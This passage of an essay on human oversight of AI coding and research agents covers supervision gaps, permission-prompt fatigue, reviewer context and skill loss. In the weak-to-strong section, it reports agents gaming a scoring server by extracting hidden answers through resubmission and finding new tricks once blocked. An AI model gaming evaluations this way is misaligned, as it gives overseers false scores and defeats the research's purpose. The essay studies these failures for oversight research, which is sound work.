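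The laboratory numbers don't apply directly to supervising agents. The half-hour limit comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent constantly adds entries to its log. The flight simulation is a closer match because people there had other work to do. But its automated system missed malfunctions every few minutes, far more often than a good agent is likely to make a serious mistake, and people knew which malfunctions to look for. The mechanisms behind these results probably do apply, because they depend on how people divide their attention rather than on the type of machine.

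### Eight agents at once

Suppose a supervisor has eight agents running and gives each five minutes in turn. A full round takes 40 minutes, so each agent goes unobserved for 35. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds, such as opening a file or running a command, it will take 210 actions while she is away.

To catch up during her five-minute visit, she would have to read those 210 actions and the 30 more that the agent takes while she is there, at 1.25 seconds each. She'll probably read a summary instead. If the agent makes a mistake at a random point in the gap, an average of 17.5 minutes pass before she could see it. By then the agent has taken another 105 actions, some of which may depend on the mistake. If 0.8% of its actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, each gap would contain one or two of them.

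She also has to remember what the agent was doing, what it had already tried and what she was worried about last time. If this takes two minutes per visit, she spends 16 minutes of every 40 catching up. Longer visits would reduce that share but lengthen the gaps between visits. If she gave each agent 15 minutes, the low end of what Bainbridge's operators took before a shift, every agent would go unobserved for 105 minutes, or 630 actions. Running four agents with five-minute visits would cut the gap to 15 minutes, or 90 actions.

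Pilots face a version of this problem when a cockpit computer takes over one of their tasks because another has become difficult, then hands it back. Ballas (1992) found that an interface that let pilots act directly on the objects on the display made the handover smoother, although it could also interfere with the other task. Those pilots were resuming a task they had been doing themselves shortly before, whereas a supervisor may be returning to work she has never done.

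Most agents run for less time without stopping than the illustration suggests. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, but a few months earlier the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand was under 25 minutes. Short turns create a different difficulty, because the agents spend much of their time waiting for the supervisor, and she constantly switches between them and has to remember what each one was doing. Most of OpenAI's researchers run several agents at once, so many presumably face some mixture of long gaps and constant switching.

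### Permission prompts

Users can lose track of what an agent is doing even when they have to approve every action. Until recently, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. The prompt arrives while the user is thinking about something else. She reads the command, sees that it is harmless and approves it. After 40 harmless commands, reading has never changed her answer, so she begins to approve without reading. A dangerous command appears in the same box as the others, so she may approve that unread too. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

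Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove they're inattentive, because a careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. They probably do, but people also reject safe plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

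In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The two sets of figures imply that 110 commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

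The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The people who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. These doubts hardly affect the conclusion, because the testers refused so few dangerous commands that users at work could refuse three times as many and still approve most of them.

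Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. For 43% of users, the rule covered everything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. Such a rule effectively permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether.

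In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt, and the tool returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from differences between the users who chose each one.

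These comparisons don't cover one drawback of removing the prompts, which is that users no longer see the agent's next action before it happens. Endsley and Kiris's work suggests that people lose awareness when they give up control over decisions. The drawback is probably small, though, because someone who approves 19 out of 20 dangerous commands isn't learning much from the prompts, and without them she has longer stretches to look at something properly.

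Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approval could also affect training. If developers train agents on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour outputs that discourage scrutiny. They don't demonstrate that this happens.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Perhaps people learn to supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found some evidence for this in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something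 needs redirecting. It argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

The number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight. A supervisor who ignores 50 routine commands and stops the agent once, when it starts rewriting the wrong file, has done more than one who clicked "approve" 51 times. She also avoids the repetition that makes people careless.

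The data support it only weakly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew the more sceptical conclusion that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Some of the increase in interruptions may also come from how interventions are counted, because a user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Not every interruption corrects the agent. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct Claude in roughly three turns out of a hundred. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns needed correcting, which Anthropic didn't measure.

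Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The Claude Code figures suggest that users do adjust their habits within a few hundred sessions, but they don't show that the new habits help users catch more faults. The experiment with the testers doesn't settle this either, since it compared a classifier with people answering prompts and didn't include experienced users who step in when they choose.

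Experience probably helps supervisors most with problems they can notice without reading the code, such as an agent that keeps retrying the same command. It would help less with a faulty data loader that runs quickly and passes its tests, because nothing in the session would prompt them to inspect it.

An agent can also stop and ask the supervisor a question. Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The supervisor can then return when there is something to decide, even if she hasn't been watching. But the agent has to recognise that a decision is doubtful. The agent that rewrote the data loader would have asked whether to keep the leftovers only if discarding them had seemed worth asking about.

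## What context does a reviewer need, and why is it missing?

A supervisor who has followed every step an agent took may still be unable to say whether the result is right. Suppose a team tests its model every night by sending 7,200 questions to a shared server, which takes six hours. An agent told to speed this up finds that the code pauses for two seconds after each question. It removes the pause, which saves four hours, and the job still finishes and prints a score. The change is one line long and easy to read, but a reviewer can't judge it without knowing things that the line doesn't contain:

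- the purpose of the job, which is to compare each night's score with earlier ones, so the conditions have to stay the same;
- the alternatives people rejected, such as sending the questions in groups, which an engineer tried and dropped because it shifted the scores slightly;
- hidden dependencies, since another team's jobs use the same server at night and slow down when it is busy;
- earlier failures, because somebody added the pause after the server crashed under the load;
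- what a normal result looks like, which here means a score that moves by about half a point from night to night.

The purpose may be in a planning document, and the crash may be described in an incident report, if anyone wrote one and the reviewer thinks to search for it. Rejected alternatives are the hardest to find, because a codebase mostly contains what people decided to keep.

The engineer who added the pause learned most of these things without setting out to. She saw the server crash, tried the other fix, and looked at the score every morning to see whether she had broken anything. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes a "control gate" built into programming by hand: someone who doesn't understand unfamiliar code will usually fail to make a non-trivial change to it. A reviewer faces no such gate when an agent's change has already passed the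 automated tests. She can approve the change without understanding it, and she may not notice that she doesn't. The paper cites psychological research in which people greatly overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

His article is an argument and includes no measurements of programmers. Writing code never guaranteed understanding it, since people have always copied code they half understood and adjusted it by trial and error until it ran. But even that trial and error taught them something about the system, and a reviewer can approve AI-generated code without it.

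### Code review before agents

Reviewers lacked context long before agents wrote code. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft. They watched 17 developers and testers review code and then interviewed them, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the change and its context is the key to any review, and that the review tools of the time met few of the reviewers' needs.

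Those reviewers had help that a reviewer of an agent's work may lack. A colleague had written the change, and reviewers could ask the author why in the review tool's live chat. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier research at Microsoft which found that people in review discussions mainly explain the reasons for a design. Reviews also spread knowledge around the team, so what a reviewer learned from one change helped her judge the next.

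If an agent removed the pause and a colleague submitted the change after reading a summary, the colleague doesn't know the answer to the reviewer's question either. If asked, the agent may well find the incident report. If nobody wrote one, the agent can only offer a plausible reason for the pause.

### What reviewers want from AI-written changes

Reviewers seem to know about the problem. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them.

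| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers also gave less weight to an author's track record and familiarity with the code when AI had written the change. They looked instead at the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and at whether the change was small. They more often said they would run the code, check its context, or rewrite part of it themselves to see whether they arrived at the same logic. Rewriting part of the code teaches the reviewer some of what an author learns, but it also takes some of the effort of writing it.

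In Bacchelli and Bird's reviews, the author usually had the explanation the reviewer needed. Data from repositories suggest that when an agent writes the code, people often have to explain the project to the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions in agents' pull requests were guidance, which included enforcing a project's conventions and explaining its particular context. The reviewer may have to supply this context, and can't if she doesn't have it. This may be one reason why human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites this analysis, by Zhong and colleagues.

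Reviewers may still be less strict in practice than they say they are. Rahman and colleagues discuss an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The task was much smaller than a full review, but the result suggests that distrust of AI doesn't by itself help people find faults in code they struggle to follow.

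### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025, they asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve of the participants also worked at Microsoft, on separate teams. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and found four kinds of oversight.

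*A priori control* means setting limits before the agent gets a task, for example by listing things it must never delete or keeping a file of instructions that explains the codebase. Some participants put a lot of time into this, while others kept the default settings.

*Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent. Participants drafted plans, asked the agent why it proposed doing something a certain way, and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One wrote the crucial piece of code himself when the agent kept misunderstanding the task.

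*Real-time monitoring* was rare. Most participants never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked, and they noticed trouble from signs such as an unusually long run. One participant found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Participants talked most about *post hoc review*, which means checking and correcting finished work. One said of code an agent had written, "my understanding of it is very surface level", and described spending quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. After each correction, participants felt they had to go through everything again because the agent might have changed something else too.

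Co-planning is the most useful of these for supplying context. A developer who has discussed two designs with an agent knows the purpose of the change and at least one rejected alternative before she reads any code. But participants found it hard to judge how much to tell the agent. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, and agents fill the gaps with their own decisions. One participant described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project.

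When reviewing finished work, the participants took four shortcuts:

- they checked the agent's plan instead of the code;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed summaries, function names or the agent's reasoning for anything odd;
- they trusted the agent when it worked in an area they didn't know.

Each shortcut can save a lot of time and work well for ordinary mistakes. For instance, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 1.7% of agents' descriptions of their changes badly contradicted the code. The shortcuts are much weaker when context is missing, because neither a plan nor a set of tests covers what nobody thought of. One participant said that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box. That might work, but the people writing the tests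 would need the context that the reviewers lack.

Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the most worrying shortcut, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a fault by chance. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and said "they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Comparing answers can catch a random error, but if neither agent has information about the crashed server, both could easily suggest removing the pause.

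Not everybody worked this way. One participant read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Several reviewed prototypes less strictly than established systems, which seems sensible. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow, but they didn't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. Their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review and monitoring less necessary. Agents now run for longer, so the same habits probably leave more work unexamined.

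### When the original authors do the grading

Research findings are harder to review than code because they usually come without a set of tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data reaching a model that analyses tables. The agents tried to answer the questions without seeing the papers. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results, so the reviewers had about as much context as anyone could.

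Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and credit for computing power. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

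The agents' engineering produced a lot of evidence, but it didn't support their conclusions. They began with ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. They then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals from inside the model and concluding that no such signal could work. He had worked on the question himself, so he was well placed to see how little those failures ruled out.

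The study did not test whether reviewers without the authors' context would have accepted the papers. Kirgis and colleagues think that such reviewers might lack the expertise to judge them, and note that two NeurIPS committees assessing the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But reviewers without that context might well have rejected these papers too. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them, and both were hard to read. AI reviewers also raised many of the authors' objections after seeing only the finished papers.

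The AI reviewers mostly failed to give those objections the right weight. They listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents' own reviewer usually returned a "weak reject" for work that the authors considered an unambiguous rejection, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Context may therefore matter less for noticing a flaw than for recognizing that it invalidates the result. Two papers are too few to establish this, especially since the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, though newer models might do better.

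### When is checking cheaper than doing?

Some work takes far less time to check than to do. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand is tedious, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97.

Suppose a task takes *T* hours by hand. Directing an agent takes *d* hours and checking its result takes *v*, and with probability *r* the supervisor rejects the result and does the task herself. Delegating then takes an average of

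*d* + *v* + *rT*

hours, and it saves time only if this is less than *T*. Take an eight-hour task that needs half an hour of directing and that she rejects one time in five. If she already has the context and can check the result in an hour, delegating takes 0.5 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.1 hours. If she first has to spend five hours learning what an author would have known, it takes 8.1 hours and she might as well have done the work. Approving without a check takes half an hour, plus whatever the mistakes cost later.

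Anthropic describes a case in which the diagnosis was very easy to check. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Anthropic reports that in about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag, reproduced them reliably and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally take two or three days. An engineer who couldn't have found the cause herself can still check the diagnosis by switching the flag on and off. She would need more context to know whether someone had set the flag for a good reason.

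### A research problem with a clear score

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project brought the same kind of check to research. Its agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers recovered 23%. In the main experiment, a strong model learned to judge which of two chat responses was better, using labels from a much weaker model. The agents sent their predictions to a server, which scored them against correct answers that the agents couldn't see. Nobody had to follow an agent's reasoning to learn how well its method scored. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them.

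The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers only tuned four existing methods, while the nine agents could invent their own and get them scored as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made the test set more like a practice set. Anthropic also chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, according to its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

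A high score could come from a good method or from a way around the problem. In a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. In a coding version, where the task was to predict whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new answer was right.

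The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and when they blocked them, agents found new ones. Recognising a trick required knowing that the work was meant to find out how to learn from a weak supervisor. An agent that reads the answers off the server gets an excellent score without helping anyone find that out.

The score also covered only one dataset and one pair of small models. On other kinds of task, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another of the top methods recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems, and the gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect the gain was small because their way of extracting the model's preferences was crude. Anthropic calls the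 method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task. Neither a single trial of one method nor the 97% score is enough to tell whether the other methods would work at that scale.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. A later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents to correct faults such as deception in language models, partly because benchmarks for these faults already existed. It suggests that current agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. It distinguishes these problems from harder tasks that people have to judge themselves, where flawed judgement can let an agent's errors through.

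### Does real review take back the time that automation saves?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that an organisation can't have both the full time savings of AI and real human oversight of it. Their paper is about policing and has not yet been peer reviewed. When a narrow tool estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, an officer can use what she knows about the case to judge whether the estimate makes sense, without redoing the calculation. But a general-purpose model that summarises a case file is doing the officer's own analysis. To find an error in the summary, she has to know the correct analysis already, which makes the summary redundant, or work it out herself, which means doing the work again. In the formula above, *v* rises until it is about as large as *T*.

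This is too strong as a general claim. The engineer with the debugging flag could confirm the answer without deriving it, and so could Wen and colleagues when a method scored well on new data. Even with a case summary, part of the checking is quick, because an officer can look up each statement in the file. Finding out what the summary omits is slow, because she has to read the whole file. Relins and Birks are right about omissions, and many of the faults that reviewers miss for lack of context are omissions, including the data loader silently dropping the tutoring transcripts.

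They also doubt checks that take little effort, citing a 2025 study by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its automated tests was often unfit for use. Models have improved since, but the tricks in the weak-to-strong project show the same weakness in a check that researchers had worked hard to protect.

Their argument fits open-ended research best. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because an expert needs days to grade each one in depth. The papers' authors could judge the agents' work so well because they had already worked on their own papers for months. A supervisor who delegates a new question won't have done that work.

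The conflict is less severe for routine work on a single system, because a supervisor can reuse the same context. If the five hours of learning in the earlier example cover ten similar tasks, the tasks take 5 + 10 × 3.1 = 36 hours in total, compared with 80 by hand. She would save much less if she reviewed a different system every day, or if agents changed this one so quickly that she had to keep relearning it.

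## Does relying on agents weaken the ability to check them?

A supervisor who keeps having to relearn a system needs the skill to do so, and delegating to agents may erode that skill. Mitchell and colleagues put the worry in four words: "oversight degrades the overseer". People who share it often run together three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence:

- *People who delegate never learn a new skill.* An engineer who has always left parallel programming to agents doesn't know how it usually goes wrong. To test this, researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it.
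- *Experts lose a skill they had.* An engineer who used to debug parallel code easily no longer can. Researchers would have to test the same experts before and after a long period of delegating, alongside similar experts who kept doing the work by hand.
- *Experts keep the skill but lose knowledge of a particular system.* An engineer could debug almost any data loader, but she doesn't know how her own team's works because an agent rewrote it. Researchers can have the same people inspect code they wrote and code they delegated, so that differences in skill can't explain the result.

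An expert might relearn one system in days, but relearning a skill can take years. A team can lose a skill even if no individual does. If two of a team's twenty experts leave each year and their replacements have always delegated this work to agents, half the team lacks the skill after five years.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

The best-known evidence that delegating prevents learning comes from a randomized experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had all used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. In the experiment, they used Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Trio helps programmers write code that does other work while it waits for something, such as a download.

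After a warm-up, the participants had 35 minutes to build two features. One group worked without AI, and the other had an assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work quickly. Nobody could use AI in the quiz, which focused on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

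The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which published the study as its own research. The gap, about three-quarters of a standard deviation, is large for so short a task, and it was widest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. People without AI ran into more errors, and the researchers suspect they learned to debug by fixing them.

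The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
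| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So using AI didn't rule out learning, but of the 12 who did well, seven had written the code themselves and only five had let the assistant write code. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more curious to begin with. Anthropic doesn't claim that the way people used AI caused the difference in scores.

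The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show how much either group would remember a year later. Some evidence suggests longer effects in students. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems AI could help with, and this had a lasting negative effect on their results in later supervised tests of what they had retained.

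These results matter for senior researchers too, because AI research constantly produces new libraries and techniques, and everyone is a beginner at some of them. An expert would probably learn Trio faster than a junior engineer, with or without AI, because she already knows similar libraries.

### Knowing code that somebody else wrote

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people knew particular code. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small program by hand and another with help from a language model in a chat window. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. The researchers hadn't mentioned this task beforehand, so that nobody would study the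 code unusually closely.

| Program | Faults found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Because the same people did all three, the differences can't come from one group having better programmers. Memory seems to explain part of the gap. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the code written with AI.

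The result is fairly encouraging for AI use. Writing with AI took about 15 minutes instead of 25, and people still understood the code far better than code they had never seen. But these participants often had to supply context and repair the model's mistakes, which probably helped them understand the code. A supervisor who gives an agent a large task and gets back a working solution may understand it only about as well as the participants understood the unseen code. Participants who kept more of the model's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault.

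In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe with one of two tools. One was an agent that edited their code directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a particular piece changed.

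The agent's users met more of the requirements in less time but scored much lower on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Everyone then had to add features, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better at this, but they had started from more complete programs, and when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the agent's users did worse.

In both groups, students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better. This is encouraging for senior engineers, who start with more knowledge. But among students who used the agent, prior knowledge did not predict who would submit a working game. A manager who judged these students by their first submissions would have had trouble telling who understood the code.

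Smaller studies have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, 15 people did better on tasks in an existing codebase when they used AI but understood the codebase no better.

### Do experts lose skills they already had?

Experts plausibly lose skills they stop practising, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. The evidence that this happens in AI-assisted work is much weaker than the evidence about learning or knowledge of particular code.

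Mitchell and colleagues and Bodkin and colleagues both cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a study that used electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Over three sessions, 18 people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them, and that these differences did not fully disappear when they wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this effect "cognitive debt".

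In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. Some of the paper's comparisons use two to four essays per group. The paper reports up to 1,000 statistical analyses of the brain recordings but doesn't make clear how it corrected for chance findings, and it gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The comment also points out that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more delegation brings more cognitive debt.

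Even if the memory findings are right, they mostly show that people remember less of an essay they didn't write, which is like an engineer knowing less about their own codebase. They don't show that anyone became a worse writer. The fourth session came closer to testing for a lost skill, but it was small, reused essay topics and had no comparison group that kept the same tool.

Oertel and colleagues cite more relevant evidence, a study that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory when people had to find their own way. This makes it more plausible that engineers could lose skills by relying on agents, but navigating a town is too different from debugging a training run to show how fast that would happen.

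Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience (2026)* said that with AI they less often read documentation or ran code one step at a time in a debugger, and more often lost track of what their code should do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI, so they may still get much of the practice that matters for review. The survey recorded perceptions at one point in time and didn't test anyone's skill.

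Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, goes further. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work done by models. He is well placed to notice such a change, but it isn't clear from his remark how much of it is due to lost skill rather than unfamiliar code or lost motivation.

Short experiments with learners do not measure what happens to senior researchers over years. The participants had little of the relevant skill to lose, and each coding experiment tested them within a single session. An AI company could run a better test by having its researchers debug code without AI now and again in two years, using code that none of them had seen. Unfamiliar code would keep their knowledge of the company's systems from affecting the scores. Finding a comparison group would be harder,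 because few researchers at these companies still do everything by hand.

### The compiler precedent

Losing a skill matters only if people still need it. Programmers stopped reading machine code but kept control of their programs, and Chan and colleagues cite this as a precedent for AI.

Because compilers follow fixed rules, programmers gave up one skill but kept their knowledge of the program. Two compilers may translate the old data loader into quite different instructions, but both versions will carry leftover examples into the next batch because the source code requires it. Compiler bugs can be subtle, as Chan and colleagues note, but they are rare enough that programmers seldom need to check the translation.

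Two agents given the request "speed up the data loading" may handle leftover data differently, with one keeping it and the other discarding it. Both have done what the supervisor asked, so neither produces an error message, and she can't tell which result she got by rereading her request. Programmers also keep their source code and recompile it after each change, whereas a request to an agent is often used once. The next engineer has to start from the code the agent wrote, because it is the only exact description of how the program behaves.

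*Djinnlang* (2026) shows what it would take to make the comparison valid. In this experimental programming language, people write only specifications, and a language model writes the code and a proof that it meets them. The system also requires a proof that each specification is unambiguous, so the model can't decide what the program should do. The paper concludes that "the generated code never needs to be read". With this system, the supervisor would have had to specify what the data loader does with leftover examples before the model wrote any code. She could still have chosen wrongly, but she would have made the choice knowingly.

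The proofs currently take a lot of work, and many requests in AI research have no exact specification to prove. For example, nobody can write down in advance what would count as a correct answer to "find out whether the tutoring transcripts help". The comparison to compilers fits narrow translation jobs better, such as moving a program from one language to another, because the old program already defines the right behaviour.

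*The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes another approach, in which a language model writes a small conventional program that makes the changes. If 300 files need the same edit, a reviewer can read one script instead of 300 edits, but she still has to know whether the edit is right for every file.

### Learning from AI and using the time it saves

AI can also teach people about code they don't know. The engineers who asked the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study for explanations generally did well. An engineer who joins a project can question an agent for as long as she likes without interrupting a colleague. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), most users reported productivity gains, and understanding code was one of the main areas where they saw them.

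AI help is probably best for general knowledge and weakest for context that nobody wrote down. Students in *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) said that ChatGPT explained why their programs behaved incorrectly but could recommend wrong fixes when it lacked the full context of the system. An agent that can search the whole codebase would do better.

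People also have to want the explanation. Many seem to know when they need one, since participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. Yet the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding less.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the time agents save could go to oversight. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants saved about ten minutes by using AI, but screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they checked their work. Of the 35 participants, 27 ran the tests on the program written with AI, and 25 did so on the one written by hand. One participant recalled thinking "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self".

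The participants had little reason to be more careful with a practice exercise, and an engineer who will have to maintain the code might check it more thoroughly. But the developers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* reported that when they used AI in their own work, they reviewed fewer pull requests and switched between tasks more often. An employer who wants the hours AI saves to go to oversight will probably have to set them aside for it.

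## What gets past human approval, and how soon is it found?

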